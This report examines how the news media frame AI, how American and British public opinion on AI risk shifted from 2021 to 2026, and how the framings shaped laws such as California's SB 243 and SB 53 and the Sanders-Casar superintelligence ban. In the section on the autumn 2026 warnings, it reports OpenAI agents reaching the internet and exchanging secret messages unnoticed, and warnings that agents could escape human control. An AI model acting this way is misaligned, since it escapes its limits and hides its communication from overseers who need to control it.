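| Ban more powerful AI, or require safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| Ban local data centres, or allow them with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

Support for the data-centre ban fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails, although the ban was worded identically in both questions. Voters may still have been consistent, since someone who prefers safety standards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation, would choose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. In the debate over banning more powerful AI, campaigners for a ban can accurately quote 63% and opponents 21%.

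The contents of each option matter too. The data-centre guardrails included transparency rules, security standards and retraining for workers, so some people may have chosen that option for the retraining. Across eight questions about federal oversight of AI, support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory standards over no regulation. The AI Policy Institute takes this as evidence that support holds up when the wording changes, and a majority did favour oversight on every question. But the 19-point range is nearly three times the effect of Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic speech, so a change in the question can easily be mistaken for a change in opinion.

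## How do the news media frame AI, and has public opinion followed?

In an experiment, researchers choose which message people read, but outside one, people form their views of AI from years of news, from using it and from talking to each other. Researchers therefore have to compare records of coverage with repeated polls. American opinion turned sharply against AI in 2023, at about the time that coverage in richer countries became more worried, but it is much harder to show that the coverage caused the change.

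### How researchers code an article

In a content analysis, researchers choose outlets, dates and search words, then write a codebook, a list of questions that a coder answers about each article. *Utopian or dystopian?* (Deng and Matthes, 2023) describes the codebook that Chuan, Tsai and Chou used for AI stories in five American newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Coders gave each article one of eight topics, including business, ethics and science fiction. They marked its view of AI as positive, negative or mixed, then recorded specific benefits and risks. The risks included lost jobs, loss of privacy and a "run-away train".

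How a study counts mixed articles can change its main result. Suppose that 40 of 100 articles are positive, 25 are negative and 35 are mixed. A researcher could truthfully report that 25% of the articles are negative or, by including the mixed ones, that 60% contain criticism.

Deng and Matthes used a different method to study news about the metaverse, a proposed network of shared virtual worlds. Their coders recorded Entman's four elements of a frame (problem, cause, moral judgement and remedy) separately, and a computer then grouped articles that they had coded similarly. The coders never named an overall frame, so they were less likely to find the one they expected. Most of the widely shared stories were optimistic, but more than a third were strongly negative.

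Two people usually code some of the same items separately to check that the codebook gives consistent results. A common measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, Bucchi, Neira-Mellado and colleagues (2026) report how closely coders agreed when classifying headlines, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Coders scored 0.84 for the problem a headline described, but only 0.68 for its moral judgement and 0.67 for its remedy. At 0.67, coders still disagree a third as often as they would by chance. A count of topics is therefore more reliable than a claim about how positive the news is.

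### Coverage before and after ChatGPT

Chuan and colleagues found that the five American newspapers mentioned AI's benefits more often than its risks, but described the risks more specifically. Their coverage was mainly about business and technology. Roe and Perkins found that warnings of impending danger were prominent in British headlines by early 2023. In their review of earlier research, Bucchi and colleagues see the same change in richer countries, where coverage was balanced or optimistic until 2023 and then became less positive, with more attention to risk. Coverage in poorer countries mostly stayed positive.

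Bucchi and colleagues collected 1,466 articles published up to October 2024 on six Chilean news sites, all with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline. About 69% dated from the last two years. A program sorted the articles into topics by finding words that tend to appear together, and the researchers read examples from each topic to name it. They then counted words that a standard dictionary links to emotions such as fear or joy. The table shows the three largest topics in each period and the emotions that stood out in them.

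| Size | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | AI and human identity: joy, surprise | Generative AI and the limits of knowledge: sadness, anger |
| Second | New laws for AI's risks: fear, trust | Faster medical advances: joy |
| Third | Replacement of workers: fear, trust | Progress without mention of risks: trust |

The study's subtitle, "From concern to optimism", fits the second and third rows but not the first, because coverage of the largest topic became gloomier. That topic and medicine together made up 77% of the later articles.

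However, the emotion counts are a weak guide to what journalists thought of AI. Bucchi and colleagues attribute the anger and disgust in the medical stories to the names of diseases. The gloomiest topic included stories in which AI predicted devastating earthquakes, so the earthquakes may also explain some of its sadness. The change in topics is better evidence. Laws and job losses, two of the three largest topics before 2023, gave way to hospitals and general progress.

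The choice of articles also affected the result. Valderrama and colleagues' earlier study of four Chilean newspapers found that topics did not change significantly from 2008 to 2023 and that industry hype dominated throughout. Bucchi and colleagues attribute the difference to their larger set of outlets and narrower search. A search limited to headlines finds articles mainly about AI but misses those that mention it only in the body text, such as a story about a hospital that uses AI.

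### Few stories about extinction

Existential risk takes up a small part of the news. Allaham and colleagues found that its share was 7.2% among articles about AI's negative effects, and its share of all AI news is probably lower. If half of all AI articles discussed negative effects, and the other half never mentioned extinction, the share would be 3.6%.

The 25 AI scholars interviewed in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) thought instead that extreme stories dominated public discussion. The hopeful stories presented AI as the answer to the world's problems or as a kind of magic, and the frightening ones were about superintelligent machines or threats to people's own jobs and safety. The scholars felt that stories about ordinary uses, such as cooking, gardening and care for the elderly, were missing. They blamed the media, science-fiction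 writers and technology companies for chasing attention.

The interviews and the article counts can both be accurate. The scholars were also thinking of films and novels, and one story about killer robots may be more memorable than 13 about company profits. The interviews show only what the scholars noticed, so they can't establish that extreme accounts dominate the news.

Official documents may contain even fewer accounts of humanlike or superhuman AI than news coverage does. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, applied Bory and colleagues' distinction between strong and weak narratives to eight World Health Organization documents about future technology, published from 2021 to 2024. Strong narratives, which describe humanlike or superhuman AI, were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they made the work seem urgent. The rest of the documents covered problems such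 as poor data, bias and unequal access. Someone who read only the introductions would get the wrong idea of the documents, and headlines may mislead people about news articles in the same way.

### Sorting the debate into camps

In September 2026, after a series of warnings from inside the AI industry, several news organisations published guides to who believed what. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) contrasted Amodei's warning that AI could wipe out humanity with the response of Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who dismissed it. A guide by the news agency AFP, which eNCA published as *Doomers and boosters* (2026), added a third group.

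AFP classes Amodei, Hinton and Yudkowsky as "doomers", and Andreessen, Huang and the computer scientist Yann LeCun as "accelerationists". It places OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a cautious middle group. But people in the same group hold different views. Amodei rejects the halt that Yudkowsky demands, and LeCun's scientific doubts about existential danger differ from Andreessen's hostility to regulation. AFP defines the middle group by its companies' public behavior, which reveals little about what their leaders expect AI to do.

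The biggest gap in AFP's guide is that it has no group for people who mainly object to AI's present harms. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for NPR, McQue (2026) described a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides. The people pictured with McQue's guide include Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher known for work on bias, and the right-wing populist Steve Bannon, neither of whom appears in AFP's guide.

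The forum post *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* explains why two camps are too few to describe the debate. It divides people into doomers, boosters and "realists", who care most about present harms, and argues that any two of these groups agree on something important that the third denies.

| Groups that agree | What they agree on | Who disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Doomers and realists | AI poses serious risks | Boosters |
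| Realists and boosters | Existential risk should not be a big worry now | Doomers |
| Boosters and doomers | AI is improving extremely fast | Realists |

A journalist who sorts everyone into two camps misrepresents the realists, either by grouping them with the doomers, because both want restrictions, or with the boosters, because both dismiss the idea of an AI takeover. "Realist" is also a flattering name for a group that has been wrong about how fast AI would advance. AI's progress has instead supported the view in the last row.

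Writers who divide the AI debate into two camps do not always mean the same two. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) criticises a split between "Ethics" and "Alignment", stereotypes of people concerned with present harms and people concerned with controlling advanced AI. Both groups would be on the worried side of a debate between doomers and boosters. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, also separates worry about the far future from alarm about chatbots and deepfakes.

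The camps don't follow party lines either. Justen notes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. He first gave the guide as a talk to new AI journalists, and he discloses that the journalism centre where he works gets money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder involved in the debate. People with a stake in the debate may therefore be teaching journalists how to divide it into camps.

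Qureshi (2026) interviewed the writer Jasmine Sun about another group, "AI populists", who see AI as a way for corporate elites to gain power at everyone else's expense. They have mostly acted through protests and votes against data centres. AFP's guide to well-known people mentions opposition to data centres only in a sentence about Huang. Such a guide will tend to miss a movement made up largely of local residents.

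### Concern about AI since 2021

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI are rare. One of the best series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited.

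| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Overall concern has barely changed since, but only because a 13-point rise among people under 30 offset a 12-point fall among those aged 50 to 64. Anyone attributing these shifts to a general change in the news would have to explain why the two groups moved in opposite directions.

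In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Pew's figures don't show this dip. The two pollsters asked different questions, and a person who tells Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good can still tell Pew they are more worried than excited. Both pollsters found the sharpest recent change among young adults. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people under 30 who saw more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

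Worry about jobs may explain part of this. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a rise among all adults from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

People had been less gloomy about their own work than about the national job market. YouGov (2025) reported that 31% of American workers expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry, down from 48% ten months earlier. About 35% worried about losing their own job or hours, the same as in 2023. Workers can judge their own workplace from experience, but most people learn about the national job market from the news or other people. This gap between personal and national expectations is some of the better evidence that news coverage affects public opinion, though it doesn't show which coverage does.

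A December 2025 survey found that 69% of adults in Britain were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited, according to *What the UK public thinks about AI*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. The report also cites a separate series of surveys in which support for regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25.

### Fear of human extinction

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

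| Poll | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| YouGov, November–December 2024, reported by MarketingProfs | 1,110 | 36% |
| YouGov, March 2025 | – | 37% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Fear of extinction fell by ten points during the first 20 months, although prominent scientists and executives issued their best-known warning early in that period. The six-point rise measured in 2025 is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them would be about 5.7 points (4 × √2), almost as large as the rise.

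The question is also ambiguous, because a person who thinks extinction would be terrible but very unlikely could reasonably answer either "very concerned" or "not at all concerned". The figures may change because people revised their estimate of the danger, or only because they were thinking about the subject more.

Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Democrats were also more concerned than Republicans about AI's risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered them very serious.

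Other polls taken around the time of the September warnings found more concern about extinction. Common Dreams reported one in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day and possibly about the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned.

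YouGov's 43% and Quinnipiac's 73% 15 months later can't be compared directly, because the questions were different. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with than YouGov's statement that AI will end the human race. YouGov's figures for liberals are better evidence of a rise, because they come from the same pollster and cover the same subject.

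In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, before the warnings. It found that 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed in six months. More were concerned about people using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about AI agents acting on their own (33%). Most wanted AI development to slow down or stop until experts could evaluate its safety, but only 30% chose a stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not end it.

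### Concern is not salience

None of these figures shows how high AI ranks among people's priorities, because a poll that asks only about AI doesn't make people weigh it against other concerns. In April 2023, YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. When YouGov asked people in August 2025 to name up to three of the most likely causes, 55% named nuclear war, 34% named climate change, and 26% named a pandemic.

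Even these rankings cover only catastrophes. To measure how important AI is to people, a pollster would have to let them choose between it and issues such as prices or health care. The British report argues that AI is already part of those issues, because people encounter it in pricing, hiring and medical appointments, often without recognising it. This might explain why AI could affect votes even though few people name it as a problem. But voters who are angry about their rent are not yet worried about AI if they don't know that software helped to set it.

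Internet searches, such as the Google figures that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, give another indication of attention. Google's public tool doesn't give the number of searches. It gives an index:

index = 100 × (a term's share of searches in one week / the highest share on the chart)

A term such as "AI extinction" can therefore look flat only because it shares a chart with a much more popular one. People also search for what they want to find out, so someone who has feared extinction for years may have no reason to look it up. Searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news of a teenager's suicide. The rise is good evidence that the death made people curious about regulation, but it can't show whether they supported it or how long their interest lasted.

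### Did the coverage change opinion?

Coverage in richer countries and American opinion both became more worried around 2023, as we would expect if the news influenced people. But Pew's measure of American worry changed by +1, +14, −1, −1 and +2 points from year to year, so almost all of the correlation comes from a single year. Anything else that changed in 2023 would match opinion equally well, including the number of people who had tried ChatGPT.

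Public opinion can also influence news coverage. Editors who see that readers are anxious may commission more stories about danger. A single event can also affect both coverage and opinion, such as when a chatbot causes harm and people hear about it from journalists and friends in the same week.

In Chile, news coverage of AI turned towards applications and benefits while more people came to see AI as an opportunity. Bucchi and colleagues note that the two trends agree. But Chile also has one of the world's highest rates of AI use, and its government has promoted AI through a national policy, a research centre and scholarships. Any of these could have made both journalists and the public more hopeful.

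In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so it can't have started the rise, though it could have contributed to the further increase to 47% by June.

Liberals became more afraid of AI than conservatives did, even though Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning American outlets focused on extinction. If that coverage were the main cause of fear, we would expect the opposite. Liberals may have been reacting to the Trump administration's support for AI companies, or they may have seen warnings about extinction elsewhere.

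The public also talks about AI differently from politicians. The British report found that politicians and other elites most often describe AI as "a journey" or "a path forward", but this accounts for only 2.3% of how the public talks about it. People asked to describe AI in their own words mentioned brains, machines, monsters and fakes.

Experiments show that messages can change opinions, but the effects of a single speech about jobs were smaller than Pew's 14-point jump and had disappeared two months later. Repeated coverage might have a larger effect. To test this, researchers would have to survey the same people for several years, record which news they saw, and check whether changes in their reading came before changes in their views. They would also have to record how much each person used AI, since a young adult who reads about lost jobs may also be looking for work.

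## How have the framings affected laws and policy?

So far, warnings of an AI takeover have changed what politicians discuss and propose more than what the law requires. Opinion polls are poor evidence of these effects, because lawmakers also hear from lobbyists, researchers and party leaders. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on American state legislators, but it measured their interest in AI policy, not their votes.

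### An experiment with 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six emails. The emails told a story, gave expert information, or gave only background on the think tank, and each type had one version about technological competition and one about ethics. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, give examples of the stories, such as growing competition between the United States and China, and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition.

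The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the background email, and stories increased it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10% of offices had engaged with the background email (an invented figure), 12.8% would have engaged with the expert information and 13.4% with the stories. With about 2,400 offices receiving each type, chance could easily produce a gap of 0.6 percentage points. Schiff and Schiff therefore conclude that stories and expert information worked equally well.

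Legislators, regardless of party, were as interested in the ethical version, which warned about present harms, as in the competitive version, which made an argument about national strength. Neither version was about an AI takeover, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT came out.

Engagement also doesn't show how a legislator will vote. A click takes a second, and a staff member may have made it. A legislator might attend a webinar to prepare arguments against regulation. The control email offered only a link to the think tank's website, so some of the extra clicks may have come because a story or fact sheet was more interesting to open. Interest also falls quickly when a request takes more effort. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that when they invited state legislators to take a follow-up survey, 129 offices, or about 2%, did so.

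Politicians may also follow the public. Schiff, in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether public discussion of AI helped predict what federal policymakers later said about it. It did for AI in general, but the public had no special influence on how much attention policymakers paid to ethics, and led them only when it discussed AI's economic side. This fits with message tests in which jobs did well. The pattern could also arise if news stories reached the public before policymakers.

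### How to tell whether a framing caused a policy

In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine (2026) argues from case studies that stories are central drivers of AI law because they determine what a regulation covers and leaves out. That is plausible, but a politician can also pick a story to justify a bill they already wanted.

A framing caused a policy only if lawmakers would otherwise have adopted a different policy, or the same one at a different time. Nobody can observe that alternative, but there is some indirect evidence. Dates can rule out a framing as the cause, since a warning can't have inspired a bill drafted before it. Speeches and the findings at the start of a bill show which arguments its sponsors used in public. The rules in the bill are more informative, because a sponsor worried about an AI takeover should want different rules from one worried about electricity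 prices. The best evidence is a comparison with a similar government that faced the same events without the framing, but such comparisons are rare.

### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A week earlier he had warned that, in the most extreme cases, humanity could lose control of AI completely. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to test models, and several companies agreed to let governments test theirs before release. None of these agreements was legally binding.

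Campaigners held a rival "People's Summit" two days before the government's. They accused the government of ignoring discrimination, lost jobs and election disinformation in The Citizens' press release for the event, *AI Experts, Civil Society, Advocates and Tech Leaders*. Cori Crider, of the legal campaign group Foxglove, told Sunak to stop "rabbiting on about killer robots" and pass a bill to curb technology monopolies. Parliament passed that bill the following May. Shortly before the government's summit, it had passed the Online Safety Act, which makes platforms responsible for illegal content and for protecting children. Britain therefore had binding laws for some present harms but only a voluntary process for catastrophic risks.

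Local US officials had become more willing to regulate AI before the Bletchley summit. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 of them in spring 2022 and about 500 a year later (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and the extinction statement appeared only around the time of the second, so the warnings are unlikely to account for most of the rise. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences.

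By the Paris summit of February 2025, the emphasis had shifted from safety toward opportunity. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also suggested that established companies might ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing statement.

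Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute dropped a present harm and kept the catastrophic ones, though the change is often described as a retreat from safety. Britain had complained that the Paris statement included too little about national security. In June the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

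A wish for good relations with the new American administration is more likely to have influenced the British decision than Vance's speech, because the government is unlikely to have planned a new name and remit in three days. Both countries had also elected new governments. Labour won power in Britain in July 2024 and made economic growth its priority, and Trump returned to office in January 2025. That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost, which strengthened the argument that regulation would help China.

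The most important legal change came three weeks before Vance's speech at the summit, when Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The change resulted from the election, and the speech explained it afterwards.

### Four bills in California

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has a clearer origin. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the service Character.AI. His mother sued the company that October, and a California state senator introduced the bill the following January. It became law in October 2025. Operators must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know a user is a child, they must remind the user at least every three hours that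 the chatbot is a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue.

SB 243 does well on most of the tests for causation. The death and lawsuit came before the bill, its supporters cited them, and its rules address the harm they described. There is also some evidence from other states. According to Discourse Magazine, whose writer criticised such laws, people cited the same death when discussing an AI bill in Texas, and legislators in Illinois and Nebraska considered similar warning labels.

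The way campaigners framed Setzer's death helped shape the law. They presented it as the result of a badly designed product, which placed responsibility on the company and gave legislators something to regulate. The death could instead have led people to ask for better mental health care or closer supervision by parents.

California Governor Gavin Newsom has signed one bill on present harms and vetoed another, and he has done the same with bills on takeover risks. The state's record therefore doesn't fit a simple pattern in which present harms lead to laws and takeover warnings don't.

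| Bill | Concern | Main requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophe | Take reasonable care to prevent it, and be able to shut a model down | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophe | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Harm to children | Keep children away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them | Vetoed |
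| SB 243 (2025) | Harm to children | Respond to talk of suicide and remind children that a chatbot isn't human | Signed |

In both pairs, Newsom signed the less demanding bill. Four decisions by one governor can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a bill's requirements for companies matter at least as much as the danger it addresses. SB 53 also covers the possibility that a model will evade its developer's control. This makes it a binding law based partly on the fear behind takeover scenarios, although it mostly requires companies to disclose information.

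Lobbying helps explain the pattern. Technology companies opposed both bills that Newsom vetoed. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support for SB 243 after amendments weakened the bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose requirements resembled what the company already did voluntarily.

Companies have since spent much more on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections), said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen co-founded. The group supports one national set of AI rules instead of separate state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which also had other donors and supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

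Spending by Leading the Future can't explain SB 243, because the group launched only weeks before the legislature passed the bill. The effect of its spending on later laws is hard to measure, since donors often support candidates who already agree with them. The threat of spending could also stop a legislator from proposing a bill, which would leave no record.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Congress was already working on AI when the best-known warnings of 2026 began. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to halt data centre construction until Congress passed AI safeguards. His Senate office's draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begins by citing experts' warnings of "catastrophic consequences". In his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez argued for the bill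 by pointing to workers' share of the gains, electricity prices, privacy and "the future of humanity". They evidently saw both present harms and existential risk as reasons for the bill.

A Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives then released a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

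On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's Senate office, the sponsors pointed to recent incidents. OpenAI had disclosed in July that more than 1,000 of its AI agents had found a way onto the internet and exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, which the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

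The proposed remedy closely fits the takeover framing. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison, a penalty modelled on the law against unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But it defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably meet that definition, so a bill presented as a ban on future machines might also apply to them. The bill has not become law.

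Five days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and announced that he was leaving the industry after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak to withstand the pressure they are under, though he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers who see the dangers carry on because they fear a competitor would move faster. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for controlling superintelligence.

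Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down on 12 September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), Altman supported a voluntary slowdown, and more than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the American government for regulation. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* that Amodei also warned that large groups of AI agents outside human control might seize the internet, possibly in as little as six months.

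*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that senators were debating whether to make companies demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill.

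The momentum lasted about three weeks. By 29 September the main talks had stalled, and the senators leading them ruled out any committee action before the November election. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the commerce committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". In October the committee's leading Democrat, Maria Cantwell, released her own principles, described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

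Warnings also spread abroad in November, but again mostly as language.

| Event | What it called for or described | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary |
| António Guterres's appeal | A global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | A request by the UN secretary-general |
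| *Qiushi* essay | Signs that AI models are escaping human constraints, and a possible threat to human survival | None |

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). UN chief António Guterres called for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

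*Qiushi* is the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said the essay contained the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it harder to argue that only Westerners worry about losing control of AI. But it doesn't follow that American warnings persuaded anyone in Beijing, because party leaders had already called for oversight of AI safety in July 2024. Because the essay is about global governance, it may also serve China's wish for more influence over international rules.

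### What else could explain the autumn's events?

Coxon can't have inspired the Sanders-Casar bill, because its sponsors announced it before he resigned. He probably didn't inspire the main Senate draft either. Two days after his resignation, Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) that senators might introduce a bill the following week, and they could hardly have negotiated one from scratch in that time. His warning may still have made them hurry or brought their work more publicity.

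The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon more credit. According to the article, his letter drew more than 100 million views and brought Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together as sponsors of one bill, after Congress had ignored earlier warnings from Hinton and others. It argues that Hubinger's confirmation made the difference, because lawmakers could not easily dismiss a warning as activism when a senior employee still at the company agreed with it. The point about credibility is reasonable, but Cruz's statement on 29 September contradicts the claim that the senators had agreed on a bill.

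The summer's incidents better explain why senators were receptive. Sanders and Casar relied on them before Coxon spoke. On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding standards, citing the "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and whistleblowers' accounts. Groups that work on existential risk, such as the Future of Life Institute, signed the letter, published by ARI (2026), alongside Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The groups also suggested that Congress consider safety rules for children's chatbots.

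Incidents and framing can both help explain a policy proposal. The OpenAI incident put AI on the agenda, and framing influenced which remedy Sanders proposed. He treated the incident as a sign that humanity was losing control, so he asked for a ban. Officials could instead have treated it as a computer crime and asked for better network security. As with Setzer's death, people who accept the same facts can disagree about what kind of problem they have.

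Elections help explain why the Senate stopped. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published on the same day as the coalition's letter, reported that the chance to act before the midterms was almost gone. Party leadership also mattered, since Trump still opposed regulation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus. Lobbying probably contributed, because companies had much to gain from replacing state laws with a single federal one. But senators who wanted stronger rules also had reason to reject that trade.

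Competition with China can support either side. The simplest argument against a slowdown is that China might not slow down too. But fear of China has also led to binding rules, including the restrictions the United States has placed on exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Those controls were motivated mainly by military and economic rivalry, not fear of an AI takeover, and they took effect before ChatGPT was released.

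### Did the warnings help regulation or provoke a backlash?

People who think the warnings helped can point to other evidence besides the brief excitement in the Senate. California's SB 53 came a year after SB 1047 failed, and Senator Scott Wiener led both efforts. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and the code of practice for meeting them names loss of control as one such risk. Cruz spent 2025 trying to stop states from regulating AI and lost a Senate vote on the idea 99–1, but a year later he was negotiating over a federal power to block models.

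The European example is the strongest of these because the duties are binding. But the EU proposed the AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate uses such as hiring and policing, and ChatGPT's success created pressure to cover general-purpose models. The warnings may have influenced which risks the rules for those models mention more than whether the rules exist. Cruz's change of position is also smaller than it looks, because the Senate draft would override state laws. He could support more federal power over AI and still get much of what he had wanted the year before. Alarm can therefore help pass a law that leaves companies with fewer rules overall, which is why the coalition asked senators not to weaken state protections.

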